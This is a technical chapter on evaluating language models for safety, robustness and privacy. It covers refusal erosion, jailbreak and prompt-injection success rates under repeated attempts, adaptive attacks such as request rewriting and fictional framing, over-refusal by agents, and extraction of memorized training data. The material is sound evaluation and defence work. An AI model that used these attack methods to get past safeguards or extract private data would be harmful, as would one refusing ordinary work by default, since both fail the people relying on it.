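Refusal rates are of little use for evaluating a base model, but a developer can still measure how toxic its continuations are and whether it has learned harmful facts. In RealToxicityPrompts, for example, the model continues the beginning of a sentence, and a program scores the continuation for toxicity. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses this test and ToxiGen to compare methods of continued pretraining. It also reports separate results for the safe and unsafe requests in XSTest.

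BOLD works in a similar way for bias. A score of 0 means the model's continuations are as positive about people as the original Wikipedia text, and a negative score means they are less positive. In IBM Research's tests, Granite's instruction-following variant scored −0.26 and its chat variant 0.01, although both came from the same base model. IBM didn't publish a score for the base model, so it isn't clear whether one kind of post-training introduced the negative tone or the other removed it. Because the scores are relative to Wikipedia, a model that reproduces Wikipedia's biases could still score close to 0.

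Tests on base models can also help show whether filtering the training data works. IBM removed documents with too much hate, abuse or profanity before training Granite, but it ran its safety tests only after post-training, so the results can't show how much the filter contributed. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, which cites a 2020 study, removing unsafe text from the training data may also leave a model unable to handle unsafe requests. A developer who tests a filter should therefore measure toxicity before post-training and both refusal rates afterwards.

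Comparing filters properly requires several pretraining runs, which take a lot of compute even for small models. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretraining each variant of a model with 1.7 billion weights took roughly 4,600 to 5,400 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning took about 16. Studying the effect of the amount of pretraining takes less compute, because a developer can give several checkpoints from one run the same safety training. Wen and colleagues did this and found that an earlier OLMo 3 checkpoint resisted attacks better than a later one.

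### Repeating pretraining on the same data

Testing one model per dataset may not be enough to show which dataset is safer. Chang, Kuo and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter models in DataDecide, which include three pretraining runs for each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 finished models. Each finished model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

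The dataset accounted for 49 percent of the variation in how often models failed to refuse (95 percent interval, 12 to 70), the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the post-training seed for 19 percent. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave a different result from comparing their six-model averages in 23 percent of cases. When WildGuard was used to count failures, estimating a dataset's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.4 points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages across datasets. Using three pretraining runs per dataset reduced the standard error to 2.0 points.

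Models can also have similar rates of failure while failing on different prompts. In the first batch of twelve models, all trained on the same data, the average rate of non-refusal ranged only from 0.463 to 0.512. These are WildGuard's figures, and the human labels suggest true rates of about 0.27 to 0.30. To see whether the models failed on the same prompts, the team calculated each model's rate of non-refusal on every prompt and correlated these rates between models. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly, so they divided the correlation by a measure of how consistent each model is with itself:

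$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities, estimated by comparing one half of a model's answers with the other half. The results for all 150 models were:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
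| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Training on the same data made two models' weaknesses only slightly more alike. Even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed gave an average correlation of 0.844 between the resulting models, because small numerical differences on the GPUs grow during training. The most successful type of jailbreak was the same for both models in 67 percent of pairs from one pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs on the same data.

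The judge might have exaggerated this pattern by making the same mistake on similar answers, so the team also labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Models from the same pretraining run were still more alike, but the gap in the uncorrected correlations was smaller with human labels (0.156) than with the judge's (0.203). The main limitation is the models' size. If the pattern also holds for larger ones, a developer who pretrains a model again can't rely on the old list of successful attacks, even if the data and the safety training haven't changed.

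### How later training weakens refusal

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests after one stage of post-training may stop doing so after the next. Lu and colleagues trained six copies of an early checkpoint of a small OLMo 2 model, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or discussions of harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. They then gave all six the same instruction training, which included examples of refusal, followed by the same direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

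After instruction training, the copies differed by only about one point on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The preference training then reduced their refusal of harmful requests by different amounts, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Refusal lost after web text | Refusal lost after safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
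| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

This difference did not show up in tests after instruction training. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task replaced the preference training. The safety text protected the model only when it came last in pretraining, and the protection almost vanished when the safety text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the text before it. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, 500 million tokens of safety text would therefore probably do little. Ordinary preference training lowered both copies' refusal rates by more than 20 points on average, so a developer needs to repeat the safety test after every stage.

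The same applies to customers who fine-tune a finished model. Fraser and colleagues trained two small models on everyday questions and answers, after removing anything related to safety. Harmfulness on SORRY-Bench rose substantially in every case, but it also depended on the training seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, a Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. All the versions answered the same 440 requests, so differences between requests can't explain that gap.

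To see whether fine-tuning itself caused the damage, they also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Its harmfulness rose much less than with human-written answers, which suggests that the new content or style matters more than the act of fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore test its own version, preferably with more than one seed if it wants to know how risky the procedure is.

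### Whether safety training lasts in agents

Agents are models that use tools and act over several steps, so they can cause harm even when the request is legitimate. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose. An unsafe agent guesses the dose instead of asking for it. A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. An agent that refuses to do anything typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so using the safety score alone would reward over-refusal.

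Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, first for safety and then for helpfulness. To measure how much of the safety training lasted, he compared them with models trained for only one of the two goals:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is the average safety score. The measure is 0 if helpfulness training erased all the safety gains and 1 if it erased none. It averaged 0.84 across models and settings, ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came after helpfulness training, it erased almost all the helpfulness gains.

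A model can learn to score well with one judge without becoming safer. Plaut therefore used two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and always tested models trained on one judge's scores with the other judge, on tasks the models hadn't trained on. This makes it less likely that the models only learned what one judge scores highly, although both judges could still miss some of the same problems.

These tests measure different behavior from those that found losses of refusal in chat models, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Training a chat model to comply more often need not affect whether an agent checks a dose before acting. The helpfulness training may also have been too weak to undo much of the safety training; Plaut hasn't ruled this out. Across all the training methods, safer models tended to be less helpful ($R^2 = 0.77$), even though the training data included examples that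 scored well on both safety and helpfulness. The results on how long safety training lasts are encouraging, but the experiment didn't produce agents that were both safe and useful.

### Adding a system prompt and filters

Users normally encounter a model together with a system prompt and sometimes with filters that block harmful requests or answers. These can change the result as much as the choice of model. In 2024, IBM Research tested several chat models on AttaQ, its collection of provocative questions, with and without a system prompt:

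| Chat model | No system prompt | With system prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 13B | 0.686 | 0.837 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.669 | 0.794 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.281 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.709 | 0.869 | 0.160 |

Higher scores indicate safer output. Granite scored well above the Llama model of the same size when neither had a system prompt, and slightly below it when both did. Each model had its own system prompt, so the second result reflects the prompts as well as the models. IBM gave no margins of error, and the gap of 0.019 with system prompts may be too small to matter.

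These scores are averages of the judge model's ratings, which IBM limited to the range from −8 to 1 and rescaled to between 0 and 1. They aren't percentages of harmless answers, so an average of 0.837 could come from many fairly good answers or from mostly excellent ones and a few terrible ones. An attack success rate would separate these cases. IBM's later rule against releasing models that average below 0.8 on AttaQ has the same weakness. If that rule uses the same scale, Granite 13B chat would have passed with its system prompt and failed without it, so the rule needs to specify which version counts.

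Filters, like refusals, should be tested on both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of harmful requests and a filter blocks 90 percent of those answers. The attack success rate of the whole system is 1 percent. If the model refuses 3 percent of harmless requests and the filter blocks 2 percent of its answers to the rest, the over-refusal rate rises to about 4.9 percent. The developer should measure the filter on harmful answers that this model gives, since they may be harder to recognize than the examples in the filter's test set.

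If users can reach a product only through the developer's servers, the score of the whole system matters most. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the system prompt or the filter, so the score of the model alone matters just as much.

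## Testing for robustness

Robustness has three common meanings. It can mean that a model's answers stay correct despite harmless changes to the input, such as typing errors, that the model works on data unlike its training data, or that it resists someone who is trying to make it fail. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another, so developers need a separate test for each.

### Average and worst-case scores

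Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the model handles input $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. To test stability under harmless changes, a developer chooses a set $T$ of changes $t$, such as typing errors or extra spaces, and can compute two scores:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in T}\,[s(t(x))] \qquad \text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{t\in T} s(t(x))\Big]$$

The worst-case score counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version right. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of questions correctly under each of ten changes. If it always fails on the same questions, the worst-case score is also 95 percent. If its errors under different changes are independent, the score is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent.

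For data unlike the training data, the developer collects inputs from several new sources $Q$, such as other languages, later years or another company's documents:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[s(x)] \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[s(x)]$$

A model that scores 85 percent in English, 80 in Spanish and 60 in Swahili averages 75 across the three languages, but its worst-case score is 60. A lower score on new data may only mean the new questions are harder. If human experts also do 10 points worse on them, a 10-point drop in the model's score is weak evidence of poor robustness. It's also hard to find data that is new to a model trained on much of the public web.

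For resistance to attack, someone searches for the input that makes the model fail. With $A_B(x)$ as the set of attacks on request $x$ that an attacker can try within a budget $B$, the two scores are

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a\in A_B(x)}[s(a)] \qquad \text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{a\in A_B(x)} s(a)\Big]$$

The attack success rate within the budget is 1 minus the worst-case score. Attackers choose changes that do damage, whereas typing errors are accidental. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) isolates that difference by replacing tokens at the same positions in a text, once with random tokens and once with tokens chosen to disrupt the model.

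### How much harmless changes matter

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found smaller losses from typing errors in French than Brittlebench did in English. Heavy keyboard errors lowered six models' scores by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their probabilities didn't necessarily decline less. A product that passes uncertain cases to a person depends on those probabilities, so its developer should measure their quality too.

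A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how much it loses when the text contains errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, at 71.8 percent, but lost nearly 12 percentage points when the requests contained typing errors, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 1.3. The test used 500 requests and a single random set of errors, so the exact figures could differ in a repeat test.

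Robustness also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports larger losses on mathematical reasoning than on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Letting the model reason before it answers may not help much. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason first, the average loss from three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. They also applied changes in pairs to Qwen3 8B, and some pairs lowered its MMLU accuracy by up to about 45 percent, so testing one change at a time can miss the largest losses.

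Romanou and colleagues also separate the variance in a model's results into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from different versions of the same question:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_t[s]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_t(s)\big]$$

Two models can both average 70 percent but differ in how their results vary. If one gets every version of 70 questions right and every version of 30 questions wrong, its results vary only between questions, so the second term is zero. If the other gets 70 percent of the versions of each question right, its results vary only between versions of the same question, so the first term is zero. The second term made up about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models.

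On MMLU and GPQA it made up over half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels of knowledge on these tests, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. GPQA is very hard, so guessing seems at least as likely an explanation there.

### What developers can measure during training

The simplest way to test a checkpoint's robustness is to run a light benchmark twice, once with clean questions and once with misspelled ones. This doubles the compute the benchmark needs. The developer should compare the two results question by question, as when comparing two models.

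Early checkpoints can look robust just because they have little accuracy to lose. On questions with four options, guessing scores 25 percent with or without typing errors. It is therefore better to measure how much of the accuracy above guessing the model loses:

| Checkpoint | Clean | Misspelled | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 28% | 2 | 40% |
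| Late | 65% | 60% | 5 | 12.5% |

In this invented example, the late checkpoint loses more points but is more robust. The same problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typing errors lowered Phi-4's score by 9.8 percent on a test of reasoning about stories, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved slightly. The small model may already have been close to guessing.

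A developer can track performance on unfamiliar data by leaving one source of text out of training and measuring the loss on it. Resistance to harmful requests can't be tested until safety training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training when it assesses the most serious risks. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for the final snapshot with its safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, so most published scores don't show how robustness developed.

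In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to measure robustness inside a model instead. The study covers 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from roughly the first 76 billion tokens of training. At each of the model's 16 layers, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman".

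Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the activations and recorded the critical noise, which is the lowest tested level at which the probe's accuracy fell below 60 percent. The table gives averages over the layers:

| Measure | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| Critical noise, uncorrected | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Critical noise, relative to the size of the activations | 13.8 | 15.0 |

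While the probe's accuracy stayed flat, the model's tolerance to noise fell in the uncorrected figures but not after correcting for the size of the activations. The correction is needed because a fixed amount of noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. It also removes most of the difference between layers. At the last checkpoint, late layers tolerated about 7 times as much noise as early ones before the correction and about twice as much after it. Over this part of pretraining, the corrected measure therefore adds little to what accuracy already shows.

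These results are also weak evidence about failures in use. Reblitz-Richardson added the noise to stored activations and tested only the probe, so the model never produced an answer from the disturbed activations. The model may not even use the information that the probe reads. The noise was random in every direction and, at the critical level, about 14 times the typical size of the activations, so it is unlikely to resemble the effect of a typing error. Before using this measure, a developer should check whether it predicts the loss of accuracy on misspelled questions.

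### How fine-tuning changes robustness

Reblitz-Richardson's clearest result comes from fine-tuning three copies of the model's step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's writings. The probe's peak accuracy was 74 or 75 percent for all three. In a later analysis that corrected for the size of the activations, the critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the moral-statement and fairy-tale copies runs from 0.01 to 0.91, so the evidence is weak. It also concerns a probe rather than the model's answers.

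John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned three pretrained image classifiers and attacked them with small changes to the pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three recognized more than 99 percent of the original images. Under one attack, their accuracy fell as low as 21, 32 and 70 percent, respectively. Classifiers with similar accuracy after fine-tuning can therefore differ greatly in robustness. The study has no comparison from before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made the classifiers more or less robust, and its results may not apply to language models.

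For language models, the evidence on typing errors and paraphrases is thin and mixed. In *LANTERN*, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B both scored slightly higher on one exam with typing errors than without. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, in its review of earlier work, that instruction tuning may make models worse at understanding obscure paraphrases. The evidence on refusal is stronger. Fraser and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning made the models they tested fulfil many more harmful requests. Developers should therefore repeat the robustness tests on each version they release instead of relying on the base model's results.

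### What a failed attack shows

If an attack succeeds and the judge has labeled the answer correctly, the developer knows that the model has a weakness. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with this budget, didn't work. A tester tries some subset $\hat A$ of the possible attacks, and for every request

$$\min_{a\in \hat A} s(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a\in A_B(x)} s(a)$$

The measured worst-case score is therefore an upper limit on the model's true resistance, and a better attack can only lower it.

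Sometimes an attack fails because the tester has set it up badly. In John and Behmanush's results, a one-step attack lowered one classifier's accuracy on MNIST to 10 percent. A method that repeats such steps should normally do at least as much damage within the same limits, but it lowered accuracy only to 70 percent. The higher accuracy is probably due more to how they ran the attack than to the classifier's robustness.

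Published defenses have had the same problem on a larger scale. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

The same caution applies to prompt injection tests for agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material the agent reads. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3 percent, and that limit applies only to the kind of attack Anthropic tried.

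Robustness also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen without additional safeguards.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

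$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 0.5 percent, 100 attempts give a 39 percent chance of success. But real attempts are not independent. Some requests are much easier to get through than others, and an attempt that fails makes it more likely that the request is a hard one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this by letting the success probability vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected success rate is then

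$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The next table shows three cases in which the average success rate for one attempt is 0.5 percent:

| How the chance of success varies between requests | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.5% chance | 39% |
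| Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=19.9$ | 17% |
| One request in 200 always succeeds and the rest never do | 0.5% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish between these cases. When the number of attempts per request, $K$, is large, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut that share by about half. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate for 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

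Published results for prompt injection also fall below the independent-attempts formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for the other two models come from a different test, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes:

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
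|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Repeated attempts still raise the risk a great deal. Attackers who learn from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts, because their later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first.

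The number of attempts can change which attack looks strongest. Feng and colleagues found that an attack using small random changes to the text did worse than another method on the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, but better by the fifteenth. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that places it in a fictional scenario. Rewriting led by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 answers and fiction was allowed one, but trailed by 50 when each was allowed up to five. Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal.

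They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without any attack. For half of the requests, their stricter judge counted the result as a success. This could reflect a real weakness in the model, but repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 0.7 percent of acceptable answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 such answers about half the time.

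A developer who worries about a persistent attacker can reasonably count an attack as successful if any of $K$ attempts works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works, which measures how reliable the attack is. If a request has a 50 percent chance of success per attempt, five attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success and a 3 percent chance that all five succeed. Evaluators need to report which measure they used.

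*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends setting the attempt budgets before the test and reporting results for several of them. Few developers do this. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success rose with the number of attempts.

### Fixed attacks, automated search and human testers

Developers can run a fixed list of attacks, have a program search for new ones, or ask people to attack the model:

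| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Low | High, since every version faces the same prompts | Known attacks only |
| Automated search | Moderate to high | Partial, since results depend on seeds, settings and the attacking model | Many variations of the strategies built into the program |
| Human testers | High per attempt | Low, since people differ and learn as they go | Fewer attempts, but new kinds of attack |

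A fixed set of attack prompts is the best way to track changes between versions, but developers may train on them, and a model can learn to refuse those prompts while remaining vulnerable to others. The set also becomes less useful when a developer pretrains a model again, because the new model's weaknesses may differ, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues found.

Automated search adapts to the model under test, so it can find weaknesses that fixed attacks miss. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) applied four families of automated attack to Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that only disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search succeeded on 11.5 percent of requests against Opus 4.8, and the worst result for Fable 5 was 6.1 percent.

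The number of answers an attack uses can be a misleading measure of the resources it requires. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the fictional-scenario attack used one answer per request and no search. Another attack was also scored on one final answer per request, but it first ran 250 rounds of optimization with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 in total. A fair comparison should report computing time and the use of other models as well as the number of answers.

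Human testers are most useful for finding weaknesses that automated tests don't yet cover. Their success rates are hard to compare between models, because the testers may be more skilled or have more time in one round than in the next. When they find a new kind of attack, the developer can add examples to the fixed test set and build the strategy into the automated search, and then test later versions for the same weakness at much lower cost.

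## Testing for privacy leaks

Attackers may want private information from a model instead of harmful instructions, and ordinary users can come across it by accident. A model can leak it in three ways. It can reproduce passages of its training text, such as an email containing a phone number. Its probabilities can reveal that a particular record was in the training data, which is sensitive if the data came from patients at one clinic. It can also pass on something a user told it in a conversation to a person who shouldn't know it. Each leak needs its own test:

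| Leak | What the evaluator measures | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing training text | Share of passages the model completes from their opening words | The training text |
| Revealing membership | How well an attacker can tell training records from unseen ones | Comparable records that the model has and hasn't seen |
| Disclosure in context | How often the model shares information with the wrong person | Scenarios with agreed right answers |

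### Completing a passage from its opening words

The usual test of memorization splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The model continues the prefix, taking the most probable token at every step. If the continuation matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extractable.

This exact test can miss passages that users would see. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, a model with public training data. The model's most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token ranked second. The continuation differed from the suffix at that point, so the test recorded a failure. When the model drew its tokens at random, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole suffix.

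Their probabilistic definition uses this chance. If $p_z$ is the probability that the model produces the suffix of passage $z$ in one attempt, the formula for independent attempts gives the number of attempts $n$ needed to extract the passage with probability $p$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-p_z)}$$

If each attempt has a 16.2 percent chance of success ($p_z$), about 13 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Instead of running the attempts, the evaluator can compute $p_z$ in one pass through the model, as with a multiple-choice answer. The formula fits better here than it does for jailbreaks because $p_z$ is the same for every attempt at a passage.

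On 10,000 emails from the Enron company, which are part of Pythia's training data, the two definitions gave very different rates:

| Model | Exact test | Maximum with unlimited random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.1% | 16.1% |

The rate has a maximum because the model could draw only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so it could never produce a suffix containing any other token. The exact test can also overstate what a casual user would see. If a passage must have at least a 50 percent chance of appearing, a user needs more than 17 attempts before the rate for Pythia 2.8B reaches 1.3 percent. The choice of definition also changed which model looked safer, because Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the exact test but a lower one on the probabilistic test for any number of attempts.

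With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 emails that were not in Pythia's training data. Within 500,000 attempts, 0.3 percent of these emails had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron emails. The unseen emails came from a spam dataset and may be harder to guess than office correspondence, but the gap is large enough that most of the Enron matches probably reflect memorization.

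An average memorization rate can hide a few texts that a model has memorized in full. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorized most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Developers should therefore report the worst cases as well as the average.

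Outsiders who test a deployed model usually don't know what it was trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) addresses this by choosing books that were probably in the training data, running a negative control, and counting only long, nearly word-for-word matches. In some cases, the study extracted full books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This method can show that certain passages were in the training data, but not how much of that data the model has memorized. The developer can measure the amount memorized by sampling passages from the training data.

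### Planted secrets

Natural passages make it hard to tell memorization from good guessing, because a model can complete a standard legal notice without having memorized any particular copy. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with canaries, artificial secrets that the developer plants in the training data. The developer picks a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in the digits at random and inserts the sentence a chosen number of times. After training, the developer ranks all possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. Since the planted number is random, only memorization can consistently move it up the ranking.

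If $R$ is the set of candidates, the exposure of a canary is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

For a billion candidates, this gives:

| Rank of the canary | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 500,000 | 11.0 |
| 500 million | 1.0 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Without the model, finding the secret number takes 500 million guesses on average. At an exposure of 11, an attacker who tries the candidates in the order the model ranks them needs 500,000. An extraction test would find nothing, because the model would be very unlikely to write the number by itself, but the model still makes the number a thousand times easier to guess.

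Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of compute, so developers can compare the canary with a random sample of them instead. With a sample of a million, they can't measure an exposure much above 20 bits. To measure stronger memorization, Carlini and colleagues fit a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolate.

They used the method on Smart Compose, Google's model for completing sentences in emails. Canaries that appeared once in a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10. In another experiment, they trained two models with different settings to nearly the same accuracy, and one memorized a canary much more strongly than the other. A developer who compared only their accuracy could easily choose the one more likely to leak training data.

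Exposure values are comparable only when the candidate sets are the same size, a point repeated in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses canaries to study supervised fine-tuning. The maximum exposure for a nine-digit number is 30. For eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, the maximum is 144, so a secret with an exposure of 30 would still be hard to extract.

### Why privacy tests have to start before training

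Developers have to put canaries in the data before training starts, in known numbers of copies, and keep the training text and a record of its order. The usual training curves don't reveal memorization. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, exposure peaked when held-out loss was at its lowest, before the model began to overfit.

Knowing early which passages a model will memorize would help. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast this from smaller models trained on the same data and from partly trained checkpoints of the large model. Much smaller models were not useful, and checkpoints predicted poorly for the compute they required. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, still lists how to make such forecasts as an open question.

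Newer experiments help explain the difficulty. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to study memorization. The eight core models combine two sizes (1 and 8 billion weights), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens), and versions with and without planted texts. The planted texts include invented biographies, book passages and test questions. The researchers randomly chose how many times each one appeared, from 0 to 256. Together, the copies made up 0.08 percent of the smaller training set and did not measurably reduce the models' general ability.

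The larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a text, so tests on a small model may miss texts that a large one will memorize. For the same number of copies, memorization was weaker after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. The final model had not memorized the planted texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, and it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Tests on an early checkpoint can therefore flag text that the model will later forget, and they can't detect memorization of text that appears later in training.

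The biographies also show that results depend heavily on what the attacker already knows. When the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens had seen a biography 16 times, attackers who knew most of the person's details could recover a missing one with close to 100 percent accuracy. They did much worse with only the name. In a separate test with planted chats, the model could hardly pick a user's traits from ten options when given the username. When Wei and colleagues reversed the question and asked for the username, accuracy reached 34 percent in the best case, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so the first version alone would have missed the leak.

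Warning signs may be easier to find in fine-tuning, which is short enough to test after every pass through the data. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) tracks how many short word sequences from a training passage the model reproduces. This overlap was generally higher for passages that the model later memorized word for word, and the difference grew with model size. But in a model with 1.4 billion weights, the overlap fell for passages memorized late in fine-tuning, so the signal is less reliable for small models.

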